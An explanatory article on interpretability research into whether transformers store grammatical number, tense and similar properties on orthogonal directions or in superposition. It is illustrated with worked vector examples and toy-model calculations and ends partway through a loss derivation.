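# Orthogonal directions or superposition: how transformers encode grammatical number and other discrete linguistic properties

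## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given the opening "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural. The model makes this prediction at "cabinet", a singular noun three words after "keys", so the numbers it computes must somewhere encode that "keys" is plural.

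The question is what form a transformer's record of grammatical number takes. On one account, "plural" has its own direction in the model's internal vector space, at right angles to the directions of other properties. On the other, it shares the space with many more properties than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The dispute also covers tense, gender and other grammatical properties that take one of a few values.

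### Grammatical number and its relatives

Grammatical number is the singular or plural marking of nouns, verbs and pronouns. It is a property of a word's form and usually, but not always, matches how many things the word refers to. For example, "scissors" takes "are" even when there is only one pair, and "furniture" takes "is" even when there is a roomful. Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb takes the number of its subject ("the dog barks", "the dogs bark").

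Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned the cabinet sentence into a test for neural networks. The network reads everything up to a present-tense verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Matching the nearest noun is an easy shortcut, but it fails when that noun is an agreement attractor, meaning a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number from the subject. They trained an LSTM, a design older than the transformer, directly on this task, and it erred on only 0.83% of Wikipedia sentences. That low average partly reflects how easy most of the sentences were, since a version given only the nouns still got about 95% right. With a singular subject and a plural attractor just before the verb, the error rate rose to 6.5%, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. An LSTM trained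 only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases.

Transformers do better, and every model tested in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) showed the basic agreement effect when a phrase like "on the posters" stood between subject and verb. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that transformers still have trouble with more complex structures, which people also find difficult. *Under the Hood* (2018) divides the task into three jobs: detecting the number of the subject and verb, storing it across the words between them, and working out which noun goes with which verb. The dispute over directions is mainly about how models store number.

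Number is one of several discrete linguistic properties, meaning properties that take one value from a short list. The Grammatical Features Inventory's *An introduction to grammatical features* lists number (singular, plural, and in some languages dual), person ("I am", "she is"), gender (the noun classes of German or Russian), case ("he" against "him"), tense ("drove", "drives", "will drive") and aspect ("is driving" against "has driven"), among others. Kibort's *Typology of grammatical features* describes agreement as a relation in which a controller, here "keys", imposes its value on a target, here the verb. Number, gender and person commonly work this way. English tense does not, because the speaker chooses it for the verb and no other word determines it. A model therefore has to carry number from one word to another, but can often determine tense closer to the word that shows it.

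From here on, "feature" means any property of the input that a model represents, which is how people who study the insides of neural networks use the word. "Plural noun" is therefore a feature, whereas linguists call number the feature and plural its value.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small open model. "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five tokens, numbered 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066, from a vocabulary of 50,304. The tokenizer is not designed to split off grammatical endings. A plural noun that is common enough to be a single token reaches the model as an arbitrary number with no visible "-s", so the model has to learn that it is plural from the contexts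 it appears in.

Each code number looks up a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, 512 of them in Pythia-70M. This vector starts the token's residual stream: the vector a transformer keeps for each token, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (the feed-forward block) transforms what is already in the token's own vector. The update is plain addition:

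new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

If the stream had three entries instead of 512 and started as (1, 2, 0), adding (0, −1, 1) from attention and (2, 0, 1) from the MLP would make it (3, 1, 2). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus everything earlier layers added.

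The model computes the word after "cabinet" from the stream of "cabinet" alone. The streams run side by side, and only attention passes anything between them. Solinsky and Pakhomov set out a hypothesis of the route that number takes, and it carries over directly to the cabinet sentence:

1. The stream of "keys" carries "plural noun", probably from the initial lookup.
2. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within the attention part) gives "keys" a high weight when it computes its output for the last token, because "keys" matches as the subject.
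3. The head copies the plural information across, and its output weights convert it into something like "plural verb next".
4. The vectors that score candidate words share a component with this signal if they belong to plural verbs, so "are" and "have" gain probability.

The last token's stream must then represent both that "cabinet" is singular and that the coming verb is plural. If both facts lay along one direction, they would partly cancel unless some layer erased the first before another wrote the second. Number in a transformer may therefore well be several features. Yet *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports a single axis at the last token that governs the choice between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were" in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Flipping the stream along that axis reverses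 the choice.

### Features as directions

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 1, 2) · (1, 0, −1) = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones.

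Both sides of the dispute share the working assumption that a model represents a feature as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the network's internal vector as a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature's written direction is the vector added to this sum, and its reading direction is the vector whose dot product with the internal vector recovers the feature's value. The two directions can differ.

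Suppose the token "dogs" has a stream with two entries, where "plural" is written along (0.6, 0.8) and "animal" along (0.8, −0.6), which are orthogonal. If plural has strength 2 and animal has strength 3, the stream is (3.6, −0.2). Its dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3, which recovers both strengths exactly. If "animal" is instead written along (1, 0), which has a dot product of 0.6 with the "plural" direction, the stream becomes (4.2, 1.6), and reading it along (0.6, 0.8) gives 3.8 rather than 2. The extra 1.8 is interference, the false signal that one active feature produces when another is read. Reading along (0, 1.25) would remove it here. Such a reading direction exists as long as the written directions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). Here, "oblique encoding" means a code that depends on this correction. The term is not standard, and researchers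 usually just speak of non-orthogonal or overlapping directions.

Researchers have to estimate the directions in a real model. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, used a very simple method. They averaged the initial vectors of 500 singular nouns, averaged those of the matching plurals, and subtracted one mean from the other. They then taught pairs of invented nouns to Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The captions were identical for both nouns in a pair, and only the pictures indicated number, by showing one creature for the singular and several for the plural. Training changed only the vectors of the new nouns, which moved towards the region of the known nouns with the same number. The model then chose the correct verb form more often than chance, even with three attractors between the noun and the verb. Because the model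 had never seen the new nouns next to "is" or "are", the direction seems to represent number itself, and not only which words occur together.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of how networks store information often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ. The first is whether a feature lies on a coordinate axis, so that one entry of the vector gives its value. The second is whether its direction is orthogonal to the directions of other features. The third is whether there are more features than dimensions.

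Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rotate a code for two features by 45 degrees to distinguish the features' alignment with the axes from the angle between them. Four forms of "be" can illustrate this. Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for "plural" and the second for "past". Then "is" is (0, 0), "are" is (1, 0), "was" is (0, 1) and "were" is (1, 1). After the rotation, "plural" points along (0.71, 0.71) and "past" along (−0.71, 0.71), and the four words sit at (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). Both entries now respond to both features, so someone inspecting one entry at a time would see the features mixed together. The first entry has the same value for "is" and "were", and the second has the same value for "are" and "was". The rotation loses no information, though. The dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5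 = 0, and projecting "were" onto (0.71, 0.71) still gives 1 for plural.

| Written directions in two dimensions | On the axes? | All orthogonal? | More features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes | yes | no |
| (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | no | yes | no |
| (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | only one | no | no |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | yes | no | yes |

A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually orthogonal directions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some of them must overlap. Features can also overlap when there are enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal, as in the third row, where two features overlap in a two-dimensional space.

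"Superposition" will mean only the last column, representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues state the condition algebraically in the toy-model paper. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, there is superposition when WᵀW, the matrix of their dot products, has no inverse, which happens exactly when the directions are linearly dependent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), whose definition Shi and colleagues adopt, instead requires that features overlap and that some decoder can still recover them. Overlapping features can meet this definition even when there are fewer features than dimensions, so a claim that grammatical number is "in superposition" can be true on one definition and false on the other.

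### Why the residual stream has no obvious axes

The axes matter in the hidden layer of an MLP because the network applies an activation function to each entry separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. ReLU leaves "was" unchanged in the original code, (0, 1), but it turns the rotated version, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71). Rotating that back by 45 degrees gives (0.5, 0.5), a word half plural and half past. Coordinate axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis, and researchers call the entries along them neurons. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though they often don't.

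Nothing comparable happens to the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and applying the matching rotation to every one of those matrices changes the coordinates but not the model's outputs. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained model of about 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalization step with one that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the model's loss barely changed. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) reports that transformers from separate training runs differ by what amounts to a random rotation of the stream, so coordinate 37 in one model doesn't correspond to any single coordinate in another.

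The heading says "obvious" because trained models do have a few odd coordinates. In a typical layer of the 2023 model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 entries at some point took values far outside the normal range, which should not happen if all axes were alike. The tentative explanation is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated, the network is trained, and the rotation is undone. Plain gradient descent ends at the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam ends at a different one. The odd coordinates appear to be a side effect, since models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with a random rotation built into the stream did not have them and performed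 just as well. So there is little reason to look for grammatical number on any particular coordinate of the stream, and the open questions are about angles and counts.

### The two accounts

The case for orthogonal directions starts from the modest number of grammatical distinctions in English. Nearly every sentence uses them, and mistakes are penalized immediately. A stream with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has ample room to give each distinction its own direction. The model could then read each property exactly with a single dot product, and a layer could change the tense without changing the number. Such a code seems well suited to properties that combine freely. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied tense and aspect, which combine to give twelve forms in English, and found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B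 had a cosine similarity of 0.02.

The case for superposition starts from the fact that the stream must also carry names, topics, facts, spelling and the state of an open quotation. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLPs writing into the stream have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A model could fit more features than dimensions by using *almost* orthogonal directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features are absent from most tokens, so small overlaps seldom do harm, and nonlinear layers can filter out much of the interference that remains. If the model stores thousands of features this way, we should expect it to store grammatical features the same way unless there is a special reason not to. A single property can also correspond to several features.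 *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a vector down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and found that most grammatical concepts had several features shared by nearly all the languages studied.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart. Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that wide typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. A measured cosine of 0.02 would therefore be expected under either account. Counting features doesn't distinguish the accounts either. If a layer holds more features than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap, but as Shi and colleagues note, not every feature has to overlap another. A model could represent grammatical number on a direction orthogonal to all its other features,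 while its rarer features overlap in the remaining dimensions.

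## Storing each property on its own direction

Suppose a model reserves one direction of the residual stream for grammatical number. Call it n, a vector of length 1. The simplest way to store number there has three steps:

1. An early layer adds n to the stream of a plural word and −n to the stream of a singular one.
2. Later layers add everything else along directions orthogonal to n.
3. Any layer that needs the number takes the dot product of the stream with n, which is 1 for plural and −1 for singular.

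The later additions do no harm, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. If later layers add v and w to the stream of a plural word, then

(n + v + w) · n = n · n + v · n + w · n = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

For example, let n be (0.6, 0.8, 0), let the past-tense direction be (0.8, −0.6, 0), and let the token "were" start with the stream (0, 0, 2). Adding n gives (0.6, 0.8, 2), and then adding the past-tense direction gives (1.4, 0.2, 2). The second addition changes both of the first two entries, but the dot product with n is still 0.84 + 0.16 = 1. A layer can also change the number without changing the tense. Subtracting 2n gives (0.2, −1.4, 2), whose dot product with n is −1 and with the past-tense direction is still 1, which are the values for "was".

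An MLP neuron computes a dot product of this kind before it applies its activation function, so reading a property takes one row of weights. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so the reading is no longer exactly 1 or −1, but its sign still distinguishes plural from singular. A model could also add n for plural and nothing for singular. Before rescaling, this would give readings of 1 and 0, which are the first scheme's readings halved, plus 0.5.

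### Exact reading without right angles

Orthogonal directions are sufficient for exact reading, but they aren't necessary. Suppose a model with a two-dimensional stream writes number along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so they are about 53 degrees apart. If number has strength *a* and tense has strength *b*, the stream is

(*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*)

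Reading number along (1, 0) gives *a* + 0.6*b*, which mixes in the tense. Reading it along (1, −0.75) gives *a* + 0.6*b* − 0.6*b* = *a*. For tense, the reading direction (0, 1.25) gives exactly *b*. Here are the four forms of "be", with 1 for plural and past and −1 for singular and present:

| Form | Stream | Number, read along (1, −0.75) | Tense, read along (0, 1.25) | Number, read along (1, 0) |
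|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| are | (0.4, −0.8) | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| was | (−0.4, 0.8) | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| were | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The written directions have a cosine of 0.6, and the reading directions have a cosine of −0.6 because each must be orthogonal to the other feature's written direction. Even the uncorrected reading along (1, 0) has the right sign in every row, because the interference of 0.6 is smaller than the signal of 1. A layer that needs only the sign of a two-valued property can therefore tolerate a fair amount of overlap.

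In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) state the general condition that each feature's reading direction must have a dot product of 1 with that feature's written direction and 0 with every other feature's written direction. This condition does not restrict the angle between two written directions. They construct a code in which all the written directions point almost the same way, and so do all the reading directions, yet every feature can be read to within a small error. The construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors, then adds a large multiple of one shared vector to every written direction and of a different shared vector to every reading direction. The two shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the original vectors, so they barely affect any reading.

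Such codes need longer vectors. In the example, both reading directions have length 1.25 instead of 1, so they amplify any random noise in the stream by a factor of 1.25. If the written directions had a cosine of 0.99, the reading directions would need a length of about 7. Consistent with this, Garg and colleagues prove that if no written or reading direction is longer than 1, then as the allowed error shrinks to zero, each feature's two directions must coincide and different features must become orthogonal. Orthogonal directions therefore have some advantage when a model has to keep its weights small and its readings free of noise, even though it could read oblique features perfectly well.

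The difference between the two kinds of direction also matters when editing the stream. Adding (1, 0) raises the number reading by 1 and leaves the tense reading unchanged, while adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) raises the number reading by about 1.56 and lowers the tense reading by about 0.94.

### Where exact reading fails

If the same model also stores negation, the difference between "is" and "isn't", along (0, 1) with strength *c*, the stream becomes (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b* + *c*). The number reading along (1, −0.75) is then *a* − 0.75*c*, and the tense reading along (0, 1.25) is *b* + 1.25*c*. Another reading direction for number would not fix this, because (1, −0.75) is the only vector in the plane whose dot product is 1 with the number direction and 0 with the tense direction. Negation has no exact reading direction, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to both (1, 0) and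 (0.6, 0.8).

The eight forms from "is" to "weren't" still lie at eight different points, so a sufficiently flexible decoder could identify every one of them. But the point for "was", (−0.4, −0.2), lies inside the rectangle whose corners are "is", "are", "isn't" and "aren't", so no straight line can separate the past forms from the present ones. This means no linear decoder can recover tense for every form, even if only the sign of its output has to be right. Garg and colleagues describe this as the gap between representing a feature linearly and accessing it linearly. The model is in superposition because it stores three features in two dimensions. The errors appear only when the third feature, negation, is active, so they would matter less if negation were rare.

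The same reasoning applies at any width. If a layer can read number exactly along some direction r, every other feature's written direction must be orthogonal to r and so lie in the remaining dimensions. Each feature that a layer can read exactly therefore uses up a whole dimension, whether the code is orthogonal or oblique.

An example from Solinsky and Pakhomov shows how easily one can mistake an oblique code for superposition. They use it to explain polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. A model first stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). A change of coordinates turns these into

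- noun: (0.5, −3, 2)
- singular: (1.5, 7, 4)
- animal: (6, −2.5, 1)

Every coordinate now depends on all three concepts, and the directions are far from perpendicular. "Noun" has a cosine of −0.41 with "singular" and 0.52 with "animal". The three vectors are still linearly independent (their determinant is −150.5), so each concept has an exact reading direction. The one for "singular" is (2, 11.5, 16.75) divided by 150.5. The stream for "dog" is the sum of all three vectors, (8, 1.5, 7), and its reading is (16 + 17.25 + 117.25) / 150.5 = 1. The stream for "dogs", which lacks the "singular" part, is (6.5, −5.5, 3), and its reading is (13 − 63.25 + 50.25) / 150.5 = 0.

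This is oblique encoding, with three features in three dimensions. It counts as superposition only on the looser definition, which doesn't require more features than dimensions. So finding polysemantic neurons in a model doesn't prove that the model has run out of dimensions.

### Properties with more than two values

Arabic nouns can be singular, dual or plural, and English pronouns come in three persons. One way to store such a property is to give each value its own direction, for instance (1, 0, 0) for singular, (0, 1, 0) for dual and (0, 0, 1) for plural. That uses as many dimensions as there are values. But a noun always has exactly one of the three numbers, so the third entry adds nothing that the first two don't already settle. The three values fit just as well at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane:

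- singular: (1, 0)
- dual: (−0.5, 0.87)
- plural: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for singular and −0.5 for the other two. Adding 0.5 and dividing by 1.5 turns these into 1 and 0. Four values fit in three dimensions as the corners of a tetrahedron, and in general *k* values fit in *k* − 1 dimensions as the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron. Encoding plural as n and singular as −n is the case *k* = 2.

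These directions are not orthogonal to one another. Two corners of the triangle have a cosine of −0.5, while n and −n have a cosine of −1. Counting singular, dual and plural as separate features gives three features in two dimensions, which could be called superposition, but it causes none of the usual interference because no noun is singular and dual at once. The orthogonal account requires the whole plane for number to be at right angles to the space that holds gender or tense.

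If singular, dual and plural lay on a single line, at −1, 0 and 1, the model could not make plural more likely while keeping the ratio of singular to dual fixed, because any move along the line changes that ratio. On a triangle it could, by moving towards the plural corner at right angles to the opposite side. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They prove that if a model can produce every possible distribution over *k* mutually exclusive values, the vectors for those values must form a simplex with *k* − 1 dimensions.

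They use the same idea to argue that vectors for different levels of a hierarchy should be orthogonal. Making an animal word more likely should not favor birds over mammals, so the "animal" vector should be orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". By analogy, a "noun" vector should be orthogonal to the difference between plural and singular nouns. They tested the idea on the output layer of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using word categories from the dictionary database WordNet. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. The right angles appear only after the space is rescaled, and the rescaling itself affects angles.

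The simplexes are weak evidence, however. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeats the test with five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and they also form a simplex. Animal categories form one even when random numbers replace the model's trained output vectors. A few points in Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space will almost never fall on a common line or plane by accident, so a triangle for singular, dual and plural would also be weak evidence. Park and colleagues have a more informative result. They could correctly read a category from words they had not used to estimate its vector, but not after they shuffled the vectors among the words.

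Levels of a hierarchy may also be approximately orthogonal simply because of which words occur together, even if the model gains nothing from being able to adjust each concept separately. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also occur near each other more often in text. They prove that in simple word vectors derived from such statistics, the main axes of variation first separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones. These axes are orthogonal by construction, and the output vectors of Gemma-2B show much the same pattern.

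Some properties don't reduce to a set of separate values. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature whose values sit at the corners of a simplex, such as a dog's breed, is reducible. Gender and case should be reducible too, since their values are also mutually exclusive. The days of the week are not reducible. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found them arranged in order around a circle, where both coordinates are needed to place any one day. They therefore restate superposition in terms of many small, nearly orthogonal subspaces, with single directions as the simplest case.

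### Whether there is enough room

UniMorph, a project that labels word forms in many languages with a common set of tags, offers an upper estimate of how many directions grammar would need if every value had its own. *UniMorph 4.0* (Batsuren, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original scheme had 23 dimensions of meaning, such as tense, person and number, with more than 212 values between them. *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (2018) gives the same count. The values cover languages all over the world, and no single language uses them all. A rough list for English has 21 values, with two for number, three each for person, pronoun gender, pronoun case, tense and comparison ("big", "bigger", "biggest"), and two each for progressive and perfect aspect.

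| Model | Width of the stream | Share taken by 212 values | Share taken by 21 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 41% | 4.1% |
| BERT-base | 768 | 28% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Storing *k* values in *k* − 1 dimensions would reduce the totals to 189 and 13. Even the smallest of these models has enough dimensions for every distinction in the scheme, and only a few distinctions apply to any one word. For example, UniMorph labels "drinks" with four tags: verb, present, third person and singular.

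Counting values somewhat understates the number of directions needed, because a stream may have to hold the same property more than once. The stream of "cabinet", for example, holds number for both the noun itself and the coming verb. Some languages even mark several numbers on a single word. Batsuren and colleagues cite a Georgian verb form that marks a first-person plural subject and a second-person singular object, and they note that verbs in some languages agree with up to four arguments. A single "plural" direction could not record which argument was plural. But three copies of the English list would still take up only 12% of the stream in Pythia-70M and 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

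But the same vector must also hold which word the token is, what it means and facts about the thing it names. Pythia-70M has about a hundred times as many tokens in its vocabulary as dimensions in its stream, so it cannot give each token its own orthogonal direction, let alone each fact. Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders whose dictionaries have 32 entries for every dimension of the model, or 16,384 for Pythia-70M. They also describe a dictionary with 34 million entries that a team at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of its entries responds to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers choose a dictionary's size in advance, so these figures are not counts of a model's features, but they suggest that grammar is a tiny part of what the stream contains.

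Yet the reply doesn't show that grammatical number must share its dimension. Garg and colleagues prove that if only a fixed number of features are active at once, the number a stream can hold with small reading errors grows exponentially with its width. Suppose a stream as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's could hold a million features in this way. If the growth is exactly exponential, setting aside 21 dimensions for English grammar would still leave room for about 930,000 in the rest. If a stream as narrow as Pythia-70M's also started with room for a million, the same calculation would leave about 570,000. Dedicated directions for grammar therefore take up little of a large model's capacity, but whether training produces them is a separate question.

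### Tracr, a compiler that uses orthogonal subspaces

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler whose transformers store every variable this way by design. It takes a short program in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs the program. Operations on individual tokens become MLPs, and operations that collect information from other positions become attention heads. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves it for that variable throughout the network.

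"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" describes a compiled transformer that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. An MLP computes a variable called is_x, which marks whether each token is an "x". An attention head then averages is_x over the positions so far and writes the result to the last dimension. A plural feature could work the same way, with an MLP deriving it from the token's identity and attention carrying it to another position. The compiled models show that a transformer can run multi-step programs with a fully orthogonal code, though that code came from the compiler rather than from training.

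Lindner and colleagues then compressed the same program into a narrower stream. They inserted a matrix W so that every layer wrote to the stream through W and read from it through the transpose of W, and they trained only W. Training rewarded correct final answers and a close match to what each layer had originally produced. The model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and got worse with fewer than 6.

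With 8 dimensions, the input entry for "x", is_x and the final fraction mostly kept dimensions of their own, although the first two overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The entries for the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs, disappeared. The entries for token positions, only one of which is active at a time, shared non-orthogonal directions. If grammatical number is needed constantly, as is_x is, we might expect a trained language model to keep it separate too.

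But the setup favored that outcome. Each layer read through the transpose of the matrix it wrote through, so every variable was read along the same direction it was written in. This ruled out oblique encoding, so a variable could be read exactly only if its direction was at right angles to the others. An ordinary transformer learns separate weights for reading and writing, so it doesn't have this restriction.

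Compression changed how the model encoded a second program, which sorts a list of numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's. The difference came from the variable for each number's place in the sorted list. The compiler had given every possible place its own dimension, but the compressed model seems to have stored the place as a quantity along a single dimension. This works because places in a list have a natural order, but the genders of German nouns don't, so there is less reason to encode them along a line.

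## Superposition in toy models

When Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled program, some variables kept their own dimensions and others shared them. Elhage and colleagues studied when features share dimensions in a much simpler network, where they could set the number of features, how often each one occurred and how much each one mattered.

### The model and its data

The input x is a list of *n* feature strengths. The network compresses it into a vector h with only *m* entries, then tries to rebuild the list:

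h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h corresponds to the residual stream. The written direction of feature *i* is Wᵢ, column *i* of the matrix W. As in Lindner and colleagues' compressed models, the output step uses the transpose of W, so Wᵢ is also the reading direction. The bias b is a learned constant that the network adds to each output.

Take three features in two dimensions, written along the corners of the equilateral triangle from the previous section: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With zero bias, three inputs give:

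| Input x | h | Wᵀh | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When two features are active, the model recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely. A code like this is useful only if features rarely occur together.

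The training data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that it is active, 1 − S, is its density, written *p* below. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its errors in the loss:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues designed the toy setup to imitate three properties they believe real data has: most features are absent most of the time, features far outnumber neurons, and some features reduce a model's errors much more than others. In most runs, all features are equally sparse and occur independently.

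### Twenty features in five dimensions

Their first runs used *n* = 20 and *m* = 5, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. For comparison, they trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU. At every sparsity, its best solution represents only the five most important features, with one dimension each. For each of the other fifteen, the bias outputs the feature's average value.

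With dense data, the ReLU model also represented only five features. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more. The additional features were stored in antipodal pairs, meaning two features in exactly opposite directions. The less important features were paired first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others in arrangements more complex than pairs, and the biases became negative. Runs with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

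An even smaller case has five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense data, the two most important features each get their own dimension. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, and the model doesn't represent the fifth. At 90%, all five point to the corners of a pentagon.

The loss explains why the ReLU matters so much. For a linear model it behaves like

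Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap. If all importances are 1, the triangle costs nothing in the first sum and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 in the second. Representing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs only 1. Shrinking the triangle's vectors brings its cost down to 1 as well, but never lower, so a linear model gains nothing from superposition.

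With ReLU, when exactly one feature is active and has strength 1, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Now negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and the triangle's loss is zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps. In a pentagon, neighboring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so each feature produces a false reading of 0.31 for both its neighbors. Lengthening all the vectors until ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45 removes those false readings, and a feature of strength 1 still reads as 1. But this distorts weaker features, so one of strength 0.5 reads as 0.28. Training produced pentagons with a slightly negative bias.

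Grammatical features are mostly either on or off, and for such features it may be enough to recover which are active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the directions are as evenly spread as the triangle's, the same formula can recover any set of active features up to a size that grows with the square root of the width. If the active features are a random selection, the formula almost always succeeds for sets whose size grows nearly in proportion to the width.

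### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the trade-off needs only arithmetic. Two equally important features, each active with probability *p*, have to share a single dimension.

The model can keep the first feature and give up on the second, with W = (1, 0). It recovers the first exactly, and the best it can do for the second is to output its mean, *p*/2. The expected squared error is then the second feature's variance. The average of its square is *p*/3, so the loss is

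*p*/3 − *p*²/4

Or the model can store the two as opposites, with W = (1, −1) and zero bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active and x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, and each is wrong by x₂. The error is therefore twice the square of the smaller strength. That square averages 1/6 for two random values between 0 and 1, and both features are active with probability *p*², so the loss is

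*p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3

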